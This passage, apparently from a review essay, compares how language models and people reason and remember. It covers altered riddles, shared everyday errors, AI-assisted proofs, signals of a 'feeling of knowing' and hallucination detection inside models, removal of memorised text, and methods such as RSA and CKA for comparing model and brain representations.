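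But if the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 19, and the cards show "beer", "cola", "22" and "16", about three-quarters of people correctly choose "beer" and "16". The logic is identical, but people know what breaking a drinking rule looks like, which leads them to the right cards. So familiarity helps when the remembered pattern fits and hurts when it doesn't, and the memorisation test showed the same effect in the models.

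Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found in 2024 that language models show similar content effects on arguments like these and on the Wason task. But both tasks are famous, so models may have learned from textbooks which mistakes people make. A better test would use new problems that aren't based on a well-known experiment.

### Everyday problems where people and models make the same errors

The everyday scenes that Studdiford and Lupyan gave to people and models come close to this. The 433 questions were of 11 types, some about what would happen after an event and others about what had caused it.

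People tended to expect an action to have an effect even when it couldn't. If Ali pours water into an empty cup, the cup gets wet, and people answered questions like this correctly 92% of the time. If Ali fills the sink while an empty glass stands on the table, the glass stays dry, and people answered questions like this correctly only 79% of the time. For questions about movement, the figures were 88% and 70%. When Ali was in a wagon and pushed on it, both people and models usually said, wrongly, that the wagon would move.

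Irrelevant details also affected accuracy. If a painting is north of Ali and Ali turns around, the painting is still north of him. People got questions like this right 58% of the time for nearby objects and 64% for distant places such as Chicago. Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that people picture a city on a map, where north is fixed, but picture a painting in a room. The models were also more accurate about distant places.

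For most types of question, Google's small model gemma-4-12b predicted an individual participant's answers about as well as the other participants did. DeepSeek-R1 makes far fewer errors than people, but its written reasoning was longer on the questions that people more often got wrong, even after allowing for the type of question. So the questions that are harder for people may also be harder for a model that avoids their errors.

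Studdiford and Lupyan then looked for the source of the resemblance inside the models. They wrote six near-copies of each question. Three changed the relation, such as "north of" to "south of", which changes the right answer. The other three changed a detail that shouldn't matter, such as replacing the painting with a mountain. They ran a model on a near-copy, recorded the activity of one attention head, and inserted that activity into the model's run on the original question. They counted the head as sensitive to content if activity from the detail changes shifted the model's preference between the two answers more than activity from the relation changes did, and as sensitive to the relation if the reverse was true.

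Both kinds of head helped to predict which questions people would get right, but the content-sensitive heads were better predictors. Activity in ten of them captured differences even among questions of the same type. Switching off the content-sensitive heads also reduced the resemblance to people, on average, across the 15 models that the researchers examined most closely, and again with new questions that differed only in the object, like the coffee and the stew.

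Models that resemble people therefore contain something like an abstract "north of", but their resemblance depends more on the parts that respond to paintings and mountains. Studdiford and Lupyan couldn't look inside the most accurate models, which resembled people less. They suspect that these models also match patterns, using abstractions better suited to the task, but they have no direct evidence.

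### How both results can hold

People and models made opposite errors in one study and similar errors in the other. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Only GPT-4.1 appears in both, and the model that matched people most closely was a small one of a kind the riddle study didn't include.

They also measured different things. Fascendini and colleagues compared average scores on two groups of riddles, whereas Studdiford and Lupyan compared scores across individual questions or types of question. The same data could show both that models do worse than people on altered riddles overall and that they do worst on the ones people find hardest.

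One explanation is that people and models both rely on familiar patterns, but not always the same ones. Cooking stew on a stove is familiar to both, so both make the same mistake about stew. The cowboy riddle was familiar to the models but not to most of the people, so only the models mentioned the horse. People's errors on the original riddles may also come from habit, since "Friday" nearly always means the day in everyday life.

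This explanation predicts that people who learn the real riddles will do worse on the altered ones, and that a model trained on text without the riddles will do better on them. Luchins's results and the chess study support the first prediction, and the memorisation test gives some support to the second, but neither 2026 study tested either prediction directly.

Explaining every mistake by a pattern is risky, because researchers can always find one afterwards. The explanation is useful only when they identify the pattern beforehand. In the memorisation test, researchers did this for each riddle, so the test is better evidence than the overall difference between people and models.

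Even in a fairer test, people might notice more often than most models that an altered riddle is no longer a puzzle. A person who hears that the cowboy arrived on Friday, stayed three days and left on Monday may wonder why anyone asked. Most of the models didn't respond as if they had noticed that there was nothing to solve. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually did, so the failure isn't common to all language models. It isn't known whether people who knew the original riddle by heart would still notice.

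### New mathematical proofs

Altered problems show that models sometimes recall a solution when they should work one out. Mathematical discoveries in 2026 rule out some people's stronger view that recall is all models can do, at least if "recall" means retrieving a stored solution.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. The hypothesis sets a tight limit on how far the number of primes can differ from a simple estimate. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians ran it through several checking programs, and it passed. A month earlier, *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis.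 What Happens Now?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) covered an AI proof of a weaker version.

No model could have memorised these proofs, because nobody had found them before. Judging a model's abilities from altered riddles alone is therefore risky. Another Claude model, Opus 4.6, missed about two-thirds of them, but a remembered answer can mislead a system capable of much harder work, just as it misled the chess players.

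The proofs could still be new combinations of known methods. Alpöge's account, reported in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), fits this description. He began the search in a simpler setting, then steered it towards one in which he thought two ideas could be combined. Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Mathematicians often work this way too. If combining familiar methods can settle a question that had been open for 167 years, calling it "mere" pattern matching makes little sense. Because Alpöge guided the search, the proof doesn't show what Claude could have done without a mathematician.

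The proofs are weaker evidence on whether models think as people do. A checking program rejects any step that doesn't follow, so a model can make a huge number of bad guesses without any of them appearing in the finished proof. The old objection to the Logic Theorist therefore applies here too.

The argument for the Riemann hypothesis is hard even to follow. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The proof of the weaker version is more useful here because human experts have unpacked it, according to Quanta Magazine. They can compare its steps with earlier work and judge how much of it came from known methods.

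## Measurements inside the network: signals of knowing and recalling

People can often tell whether they know something before they recall it. Someone may be sure she knows an actor's name even though it won't come to mind. Psychologists call this a feeling of knowing. In 1965 Joseph Hart asked people general-knowledge questions and had them judge whether they would recognise the answers they couldn't recall. On a later multiple-choice test, they did better on the questions whose answers they had expected to recognise.

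If Marcus is right that models have no way to tell their true statements from their false ones, they have no counterpart to this. The counterpart would be something in the network's activity or probabilities, not necessarily a feeling, that differs between questions the model will get right and those it will get wrong, and that affects whether the model answers.

### How much the answers vary

A model that has stored a fact should give it every time, while a model that is guessing should give different answers on different attempts. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this idea into a measure. A program asks the model the same question several times, usually ten, and a language model helps to sort the answers by meaning. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other, as "Paris" and "It's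 Paris" do. The program then measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of answers in group k. Suppose a model answers a question about a stranger's birthday eight times, and four answers give 3 July, two give 15 June and two give 1 January. The shares are ½, ¼ and ¼, so the entropy is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits. If eight answers about the capital of France all name Paris, they form one group and the entropy is zero. If the eight answers to each question were all worded differently, counting wordings instead of meanings would give 3 bits for both questions, and the model would look as unsure about Paris as about the birthday.

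Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of tasks and models, though the models are now several generations old. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated without regard to meaning and 0.698 for a method based on the model's estimate of the probability that its answer was true. Semantic entropy sometimes failed because of how answers were sorted into groups, for example when "1998" and "1 October 1998" were separated. It also can't detect an error when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, and Farquhar and colleagues didn't intend it to.

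Semantic entropy has done much worse in newer tests. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, compared 16 detection methods on four small models, and it scored only 0.59–0.66 on question answering. They sampled five answers per question instead of ten, which may explain part of the drop. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, sampled at least ten, and semantic entropy scored 0.48–0.62 for GPT-5.4 on seven datasets. Depending on the dataset, 39% to 99% of the questions that produced hallucinations had all their sampled answers in a single group, so the entropy was zero.

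The sorting may have missed differences between some of those answers. On the set of financial summaries that produced the 99% figure, a version that measured degrees of similarity scored 0.75 for GPT-5.4, while the standard version scored 0.49. Li and Du (2026) add in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* that the groups can depend on the order in which a program takes the answers.

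Post-training may also make agreement among a model's answers a less reliable guide to their accuracy. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled answers from models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. In models that had only been pretrained, the share of samples that agreed roughly matched accuracy, so when 70% agreed, their shared answer was right about 70% of the time. After post-training with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, the two no longer matched.

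Their explanation for the match is relevant to the feeling of knowing. Suppose a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. Pretraining tends to correct such mismatches, as Kalai and colleagues also argue. But to make the correction from the first word, the network needs some indication of which answer it is likely to give before it starts writing. The theory predicts that the match should fail when a model has to work out its answer step by step, because the answer is then hard to determine in advance. The match did fail in those cases.

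### What a probe can read

Researchers can look for such an indication with a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled examples to predict from a network's internal activity whether an answer is right. Li and colleagues tested several probes. The table compares one of them, SAPLMA, with other signals on question answering. Perplexity measures how improbable the words of an answer were according to the model that produced it.

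| Signal | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence the model states | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| SAPLMA probe | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

The probe beat the models' stated confidence every time, so the models' internal activity contained information about correctness that their statements didn't convey. Kim and colleagues found something similar when they compared methods that rely on signs of uncertainty. Methods that read internal activity were best at detecting errors that no rewording of the question would correct, and methods that relied on the model's words were worst. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier study by Slobodkin and colleagues, which found signs that models' activity marks a question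 as unanswerable even when the models invent an answer.

This is a problem for Marcus's claim, but a probe learns from examples with known answers, so its success may partly come from learning which topics are hard. The model also may not use the information that a researcher can extract from it. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the model's internal activity and observe the effect.

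### Names that seem familiar

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, did this with Google's Gemma 2 models. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's activity into many components, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong.

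Some features responded almost exclusively to known names, and others to unknown ones. One was active for LeBron James and "Yellow Submarine", and another for the invented Wilson Brown, "Turquoise Submarine" and the misspelt "Michael Joordan". The researchers then altered these features while the chat version of the model responded to 100 questions about unknown names. Boosting the unknown-name feature made the smallest model decline to answer nearly every time, while removing that feature's direction from the weights made it decline much less often. Boosting the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

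Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the pretrained model, before anyone trained it to decline to answer. So a model can have an internal signal that a name is unfamiliar when it would still produce a birthday for that name. Post-training seems to have connected this existing signal to declining, which fits the view that models often guess because they are rewarded for guessing.

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced the connection in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it could find no record of him. A group of "can't answer" features appeared to be active by default for any question. For a familiar name such as Michael Jordan, other features suppressed that group, and the model answered "Basketball". When the researchers boosted these known-name features during the question about Batkin, the model named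 a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they suppressed the known-name features during the question about Jordan, the model sometimes gave odd replies such as "Hypothetical".

This arrangement can fail when a name is familiar but the relevant fact is missing. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. Some of the known-name features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them enough, the model declined to answer. It declined without intervention when asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. Marcus is also well known, so the same fault might have produced the claim about Henrietta the chicken, but nobody has tested this.

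The account is incomplete even for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Boosting the "unknown name" features didn't stop the model from answering the question about Jordan, and the interventions generally had to push activity far above its normal level. Still, the interventions are better evidence about process than any similarity between outputs, because changing a specific signal changed whether the model invented an answer.

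### Familiarity in people

Familiarity also misleads people about what they know. In a 1992 study by Lynne Reder and Frank Ritter, people practised difficult arithmetic problems until they could remember some of the answers. For each problem, they had less than a second to choose between recalling the answer and working it out. When a new problem combined two well-practised numbers with a different operation, people still tended to choose recall because the numbers were familiar.

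Names can have the same effect. In 1989 Larry Jacoby and colleagues had people read names that weren't famous. A day later, people were more likely to judge those names famous than other non-famous names they hadn't read, apparently because they had forgotten why the names seemed familiar.

These errors are the closest human match so far to the Karpathy error. In both cases, familiarity with the question is used in place of evidence about the answer. But a person who chooses recall and finds nothing can still stop and calculate the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku began its reply with "One notable paper by Andrej Karpathy is" and then had to supply a title. A model that reasons before it replies has more chance to stop, so this difference may be smaller in newer systems.

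### Judging one's own knowledge

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, measured the signal more directly by having seven models judge whether they could answer factual questions. They scored each judgement as the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The AUROC of these judgements was 0.52 in the smallest model, barely better than chance, and 0.82 in the largest, Qwen2.5-32B.

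They then trained the models on new facts. All seven became more accurate, but the judgements of six got worse. Qwen2.5-3B improved from 39% to 51% of answers correct, while the AUROC of its judgements fell from 0.74 to 0.52. Further training on the judgements reversed the decline. A person who has just learned the capital of Mongolia normally knows that she has learned it, whereas most of these models became worse at judging what they knew as they learned more.

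Fu and colleagues disrupted a question's subject, then restored the activity one layer at a time. They found that the judgement depended most on layers about two-thirds of the way through the network, whereas earlier work had located stored facts about a third of the way through. The difference suggests that a separate step assesses what the model has retrieved, although the earlier work used other models.

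The psychologist Asher Koriat has argued that people infer that they know an answer from how much comes to mind, and how strongly, whether or not it is correct, rather than by inspecting their memories for the answer. Fu and colleagues looked for something similar by repeatedly asking Qwen2.5-7B, as it wrote out a solution to a mathematics problem, whether it could solve the problem. Its "yes" and "no" judgements became more extreme as the solution grew longer. But the researchers measured how settled the judgements became, not whether they became more accurate, and they warn that their training method doesn't test Koriat's theory.

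Psychologists usually study confidence by asking people questions, having them rate how likely their answers are to be right, and comparing the ratings with their accuracy. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) adapts this approach to models. Few researchers have given people and models the same questions. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) reports that some commercial models judged their own accuracy better than people did on specific tasks, such as predicting the results of American football games, but warns that such experiments often have fewer than 50 examples.

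In 2025 Trent Cash and colleagues published one of the broader comparisons, covering football results, the Oscars, trivia, a drawing game and questions about university life. People's confidence was about as accurate as that of four chatbots, and both groups were overconfident. The clearest difference was that the chatbots, especially ChatGPT and Gemini, often failed to adjust their confidence afterwards to reflect how they had done. This fits Marcus's view better than the average scores do, though the chatbots were old.

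### Removing memorised text

Interventions can also test how far a model's abilities depend on memorised text. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Goodfire tried to remove the memorised text and see what was left. Their method relies on how sharply a model's prediction error rises after a small change to its weights in a particular direction. If many texts depend on that direction, the change raises the error on all of them. If the direction serves only one memorised passage, the error rises a lot on that passage but hardly at all on others, so the average stays nearly flat.

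Merullo and colleagues deleted the flattest directions from parts of three layers of the model OLMo-2 7B. Exact recitation of passages the model had been able to recite fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. On a separate set of historical quotations, exact recitation fell to 16.1%. An earlier method, which has to learn from examples of the text to be forgotten, left 60% of those quotations intact. The next table gives the range of results on tests of other abilities.

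| Ability | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Answering from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic and mathematics | 66–74% |

The model could still use facts in its context but had lost some of the facts stored in its weights. The loss was greatest for rare facts. Its accuracy on the names of companies' chief executives fell by 78%, while its accuracy on countries' largest cities hardly changed.

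The edited model made arithmetic errors even when it set up the sum correctly. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The model wrote out the same correct steps as before the edit, reaching 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. The model may have memorised sums, or it may calculate them with specialised mechanisms that few other tasks use. Merullo and colleagues can't tell which.

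If the model had answered logic problems only by reciting stored passages, the edit should have ruined its logic as well. It did not, which is strong evidence, at least for this model, against the crudest version of the claim that models merely recite. The result is much weaker evidence against memorised reasoning patterns. A stock method that appears in thousands of texts would count as general by this measure, so the edit would leave it in place. The model that says "mother" in the surgeon riddle could therefore still say it after the edit. The edit also did some general damage, since the edited model was worse at predicting ordinary text.

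### Tracing answers to training text

Tracing an answer back to the training text is another way to separate recall from general methods. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace, a tool that searches a model's entire training text within seconds for long word-for-word matches with its answer. A match means the model could have copied the words, but doesn't prove that it did, because common phrases appear in many places. The tool also misses any source the model paraphrased.

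In a 2024 study, Laura Ruis and colleagues instead estimated how much each of five million training documents had influenced two models' answers. For factual questions, the answer often appeared in the most influential documents. For simple mathematical problems it usually didn't, but many of those documents showed how to solve that kind of problem with a formula or code. This suggests that the models had learned methods from many examples rather than looking up results. But the influence scores are approximations, and the five million documents were only a small sample of the training text, so an answer could have been in a document the researchers didn't include.

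### Why people can't take the same tests

Researchers can't trace a person's answer in this way, because nobody has a record of everything that person has read and heard. With a model, researchers can also make a copy, delete a memory from it and ask both versions the same question, while everything else stays the same. They can repeat this as often as they like, but they can't do it with a person.

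Brain injuries provide a rough substitute. In 1997 Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen described a patient who had lost much of her rote knowledge, including multiplication tables, but still understood quantities. Another patient, with damage to a different area, could recite arithmetic facts but had trouble with subtraction. So recall and calculation can be separated in people too, as they partly were in OLMo-2. But an injury isn't limited to the tissue researchers want to study, and doctors rarely have test results from before it happened.

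Surgeons sometimes locate the source of a patient's epileptic seizures by stimulating the brain with electrodes. In 2004 Fabrice Bartolomei and colleagues reported that stimulating an area near the hippocampus could produce déjà vu, a feeling of familiarity without the memory to justify it. This is the nearest human equivalent to boosting a known-name feature. But an electrode affects many cells at once, and the surgeons chose the sites for medical reasons, so the experiment can't show which cells a person relies on when a name merely seems familiar.

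## Methods for comparing model and human representations

Researchers can't experiment on a brain as freely as on a model, but they can give a person and a model the same items and compare how the two represent them. A brain scanner measures activity in thousands of small blocks of tissue, called voxels, while the language model Llama 3.1 8B represents a word at each layer as 4,096 numbers. These measurements are hard to compare directly because no voxel corresponds to a particular number in the model.

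Researchers can compare a model with a person by comparing relationships between items. In each system, they can measure how much the response to "dog" differs from the responses to "wolf" and "car". If "dog" is closer to "wolf" than to "car" in both, the two systems match on that point, whatever their units are. Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman described this approach in 1970. In 2008 Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues used it to compare monkeys with people, although they had electrode recordings for the monkeys and brain scans for the people.

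### Measuring, bridging and increasing alignment

Psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists compare model and human representations for different reasons. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three aims. Measuring alignment means scoring how similar two systems are without changing either. Bridging means finding a transformation that puts both systems' representations in one space, for example to pool scans from people whose brains are laid out differently. Increasing alignment means changing one of the systems, for example by training a network on people's similarity judgements.

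If researchers fit a transformation of a model's representations to human data, some of any resulting match may come from the fitting. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe a study in which most vision models matched human judgements poorly until the researchers applied a learned transformation. The models' representations contained the necessary information but did not organise it as people do. Such a match also has to hold for items left out of the fitting, because a flexible enough transformation can turn almost any set of numbers into any other.

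Whatever their aim, researchers have to choose the items, the two systems, what to measure in each, how to turn the measurements into representations, and which formula to use to score the comparison. Changing any of these choices can change the result.

### Representational similarity analysis, step by step

The most common method is representational similarity analysis (RSA). For each system, researchers make a table showing how dissimilar each pair of items is, then correlate the two tables. The invented figures below compare people and a model on four words, which make six pairs. Rank 1 is the most similar pair.

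| Pair | Human dissimilarity | Model dissimilarity | Human rank | Model rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car–van | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog–wolf | 0.20 | 0.30 | 2 | 2 |
| Dog–van | 0.80 | 0.80 | 3 | 5 |
| Dog–car | 0.90 | 0.70 | 4 | 4 |
| Wolf–van | 0.95 | 0.60 | 5 | 3 |
| Wolf–car | 1.00 | 0.90 | 6 | 6 |

The Spearman correlation uses only the ranks. With n pairs, and d as the difference between a pair's two ranks, it is:

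ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 8) / (6 × 35) = 0.77

Most of the 0.77 score comes from the split between animals and vehicles. Among the four pairs that mix an animal with a vehicle, the correlation is only 0.2. A model that distinguished animals from vehicles but otherwise ordered the pairs at random would score 0.69 on average. Swapping the labels "dog" and "wolf" in the model's table does not change the score.

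With so few items, the score could also easily be due to chance. There are 24 ways to assign the four labels to the model's items, and four of them score 0.77. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) use this kind of relabelling as a significance test in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* and recommend at least seven items for it. Their software requires 20. Real studies usually have many more pairs than the example. One well-known study used 92 images, which make 4,186 pairs.

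The type of correlation matters too. The next table compares the model in the example with a cruder one that assigns a dissimilarity of 0 to every pair within a category and 1 to every other pair.

| Correlation | Model in the example | Model with categories only |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson (uses the size of each dissimilarity) | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Spearman (uses ranks) | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Kendall's τ_A (counts how often two pairs come in the same order) | 0.60 | 0.53 |

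Only Kendall's τ_A gives the more detailed model the higher score. Nili and colleagues found the same problem in simulated data, where they knew which model was true. Two category models scored higher than the true one by Spearman correlation. They generally recommend rank correlations, because there is usually no reason to expect dissimilarities in a brain scan to be proportional to those in a model. When some of the models predict tied dissimilarities, they recommend τ_A.

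Representational similarity analysis (RSA) does not account for what each individual unit does. When it compares dissimilarities by rank, it uses only their order, so halving every dissimilarity in the model would not change the model's score.

### Ratings and odd-one-out choices

The dissimilarities can come from activity or from answers to questions. *Why should we care if machines learn human-like representations?* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths) gives an example of the second kind, using colours. People rated pairs of colours on a scale from "completely dissimilar" to "completely similar". GPT models received the colours' computer codes and had to give a number from 0 to 1, such as 0.3 for a red and a purple.

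Correlating people's similarity ratings with a model's ignores differences in how they use the scale, so adding 0.1 to every model rating would not change the correlation. It also ignores the reasons for the ratings, which could match even if a person compares how two colours look while a model draws on what people have written about them.

Since people find it hard to use a scale consistently, researchers often show them three items and ask which is the odd one out. A computer program then places the items in a space so that their similarities predict the choices. If s_ab is the similarity of items a and b, the probability that someone keeps a and b together and rejects c is:

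P = exp(s_ab) / (exp(s_ab) + exp(s_ac) + exp(s_bc))

Suppose the similarities are 3 for dog and wolf, 1 for dog and car, and 0 for wolf and car. The formula predicts that people will choose the car as the odd one out 84% of the time.

The largest data set of this kind has 4.7 million choices by 12,340 people about the 1,854 everyday objects in THINGS, a widely used collection. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, compared people's choices with those of 77 models on 128 of these objects. They gave each model about 35,000 questions, covering roughly a tenth of the possible sets of three. They asked the models a slightly different question, which of two items was more similar to a third, and found that it produced similar results.

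In the four-word example, people and the model agree on the odd one out in all four possible sets of three, because it is always the lone animal or the lone vehicle. But when asked whether a dog is more like a car or a van, people choose the van and the model chooses the car. Odd-one-out choices can therefore miss finer differences in how people and the model rank similarities, and a single choice doesn't record how close the decision was.

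### Centred kernel alignment, Procrustes matching and linear prediction

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares tables of similarities instead of dissimilarities. Researchers write each system's activity as a table with a row for each item and a column for each unit, and subtract each column's average. To get the similarity of two items, they multiply the items' rows together unit by unit and add up the results. If Kᵢⱼ and Lᵢⱼ are the similarities of items i and j in the two systems, then:

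CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

The sums run over every combination of i and j. The score is 1 when one table is a multiple of the other. Rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling the whole space doesn't change the score, but stretching it in one direction does. CKA uses the size of the similarities, so a few large differences between items can dominate the score. Researchers use several versions of the formula, partly because the standard one is biased. Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that the choice of version can change the score a lot. CKA scores from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

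Procrustes matching treats the items as two clouds of points and lays one over the other as closely as possible. It takes its name from a robber in Greek myth who stretched his guests or cut them down to fit his bed. The method is gentler, since it can turn, flip, shift or resize a whole cloud but can't stretch part of it. Studdiford and colleagues score the result as:

R² = 1 − (remaining squared distance between matched points) / (total squared spread of the human points)

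Procrustes analysis ignores position, orientation and overall size, so it compares only the shapes of the clouds of points. Studdiford and colleagues also calculated RSA and CKA scores, which were highly correlated with the Procrustes scores. The choice among these three methods may therefore not matter much for ranking models on the same items.

Neuroscientists often use linear prediction instead. They predict the activity of one voxel as a weighted sum of the model's units:

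predicted activity = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₚxₚ

To predict brain activity from a model's representations, researchers fit linear weights on some of the items and test the prediction on the rest. The correlation between predicted and actual activity, averaged over voxels, is often called a brain score. Linear prediction does not measure how strongly the model represents each piece of information, because a large weight can make up for a weak signal. It is also largely unaffected by anything in the model that the brain region lacks.

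Muttenthaler and colleagues illustrate the difference with two imaginary systems. One uses 99% of its neurons for signal A and 1% for signal B, and the other does the reverse. The two systems would be identical by linear prediction, because each has all the information in the other, but very different by RSA, because a different signal determines which items are far apart in each. Neither result is wrong, but a high brain score is weak evidence that a model thinks like a person, since it shows only that researchers can predict the brain's activity from information in the model.

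### Noise ceilings

Even a perfect model of human representations would not score 1, because people disagree and brain recordings are noisy. The noise ceiling estimates the best possible score. If the best model scores below the ceiling, there is room for a better one, but if it reaches a low ceiling, researchers need better data.

For RSA, Nili and colleagues calculate an upper and a lower estimate. They get the upper estimate by correlating each person's table with the average of everyone's tables, which raises the correlation because the average includes that person's own table. For the lower estimate, they leave that person's table out of the average. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) follows this procedure for both brain activity and similarity judgements. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans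 and Large Language Models* (2026) instead splits the participants into two random groups and compares the groups with each other.

For brain scores, a simple formula shows how the ceiling depends on the amount of data. If the signal has variance S, the noise has variance N, and researchers average over n showings of each item, then:

ceiling = √(S / (S + N/n))

If the noise has four times the variance of the signal, the ceiling is 0.45 for one showing and 0.87 for the average of 12. A score of 0.40 would be close to the ceiling in the first case and less than half of it in the second. In some experiments nobody sees the same item twice, so *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) estimates the ceiling from the variation between participants.

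*Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically and with simulated recordings that the usual methods set the noise ceiling too low when people's brains differ in consistent ways. A voxel in the same position may do a slightly different job in each person, and these methods partly count that difference as noise. Because researchers usually divide a model's score by the ceiling, a ceiling that is too low makes the model look better than it is. Researchers often report models that score above the ceiling from one popular method, which should be impossible.

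Maier and colleagues recommend reporting a range when only the ceiling's lower bound is known. If a model scores 0.30 and the ceiling is at least 0.50, its share of the best possible score is between 0.30 and 0.60. They add that RSA avoids one source of this bias because it makes a single prediction for everyone.

### Choosing the items and the layer

A different set of words could easily have changed the result in the four-word example. If the words had been dogs, wolves, foxes and jackals, the split between animals and vehicles could not have raised the score. Adding chairs, clouds and violins might have hidden a disagreement about wolves among many easy distinctions.

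Items can also mislead researchers when two properties usually occur together. In ordinary photographs, an object's shape and surface texture usually match, so a person who relies on shape and a network that relies on texture may seem to agree. Researchers need images that separate the two properties, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Muttenthaler and colleagues also describe work on the language model BERT in which the same neurons seemed to represent song titles in one set of texts and the dates of historical events in another. They advise using both natural and carefully controlled items.

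Researchers can choose among many sets of representations from a single model. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) compared eight models with 28 to 42 layers each. They recorded the representation of each word in four contexts, including a question about its meaning and an average over 50 ordinary sentences. For a model with 32 layers, that gives 128 tables of similarities. Comparing them all with human data and reporting only the best result would probably overstate the match. The same objection applies to choosing the layer that best predicts reading times. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the layer with one set of items and reporting the score on another.

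### Asking a model and reading its activations

Researchers can prompt a model for judgements instead of choosing a layer to analyse. Studdiford and colleagues did so because nobody knows which part of a model to compare with human knowledge, and the right part may differ between models. It also seemed fairer to them to give people and models nearly the same task than to compare people's choices with a network's internal activity.

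A model's answers may not reflect its internal representations. Schiekiera and colleagues tested this in language models, using 5,000 common nouns and more than 17.5 million trials. In one task, the model was given a word and chose the two most closely related to it from 16 others. In the other, it named five words it associated with a given word. The researchers used the answers from each task to calculate how similar the nouns were, then compared these similarities with those in the same model's activations.

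The forced choices matched the activations much better than the free associations did. Schiekiera and colleagues attribute this to the data each task produces. The forced-choice task compared each noun with every other noun over many trials, whereas the free associations were so varied that two nouns often shared few of them. So a model's answers carry information about its representations, but how much depends on the question. If people and a model match poorly on free associations, the task might be as much the cause as how either represents the words.

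Researchers can compare people's judgements with brain recordings. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets* correlates people's similarity judgements with two kinds of recording, one showing where brain activity occurs and the other showing when. But these recordings are much less complete than a model's activations.

Activations are better evidence of how a model processes information than its answers are, because the answers may only repeat what people have written. But as with probes, the model may not use the information that researchers find in its activations. The strongest comparison would therefore use both answers and activations, then change the activations to see whether the answers change.

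### Close neighbours and altered sentences

In the four-word example, a broad split hid disagreement about details. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, October 2026) introduced two versions of RSA designed to detect this kind of problem. Wu and Khosla used them to compare 16 language models with one another, not with people.

Neighbourhood-weighted RSA gives extra weight to items that are close together. In the simplest form, a pair of sentences counts only if one is among the other's k nearest neighbours in at least one of the two models. If u and v are a pair's ranks in the two models, minus their weighted averages, and W is the pair's weight, then:

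NW-RSA = Σ Wuv / √(Σ Wu² × Σ Wv²)

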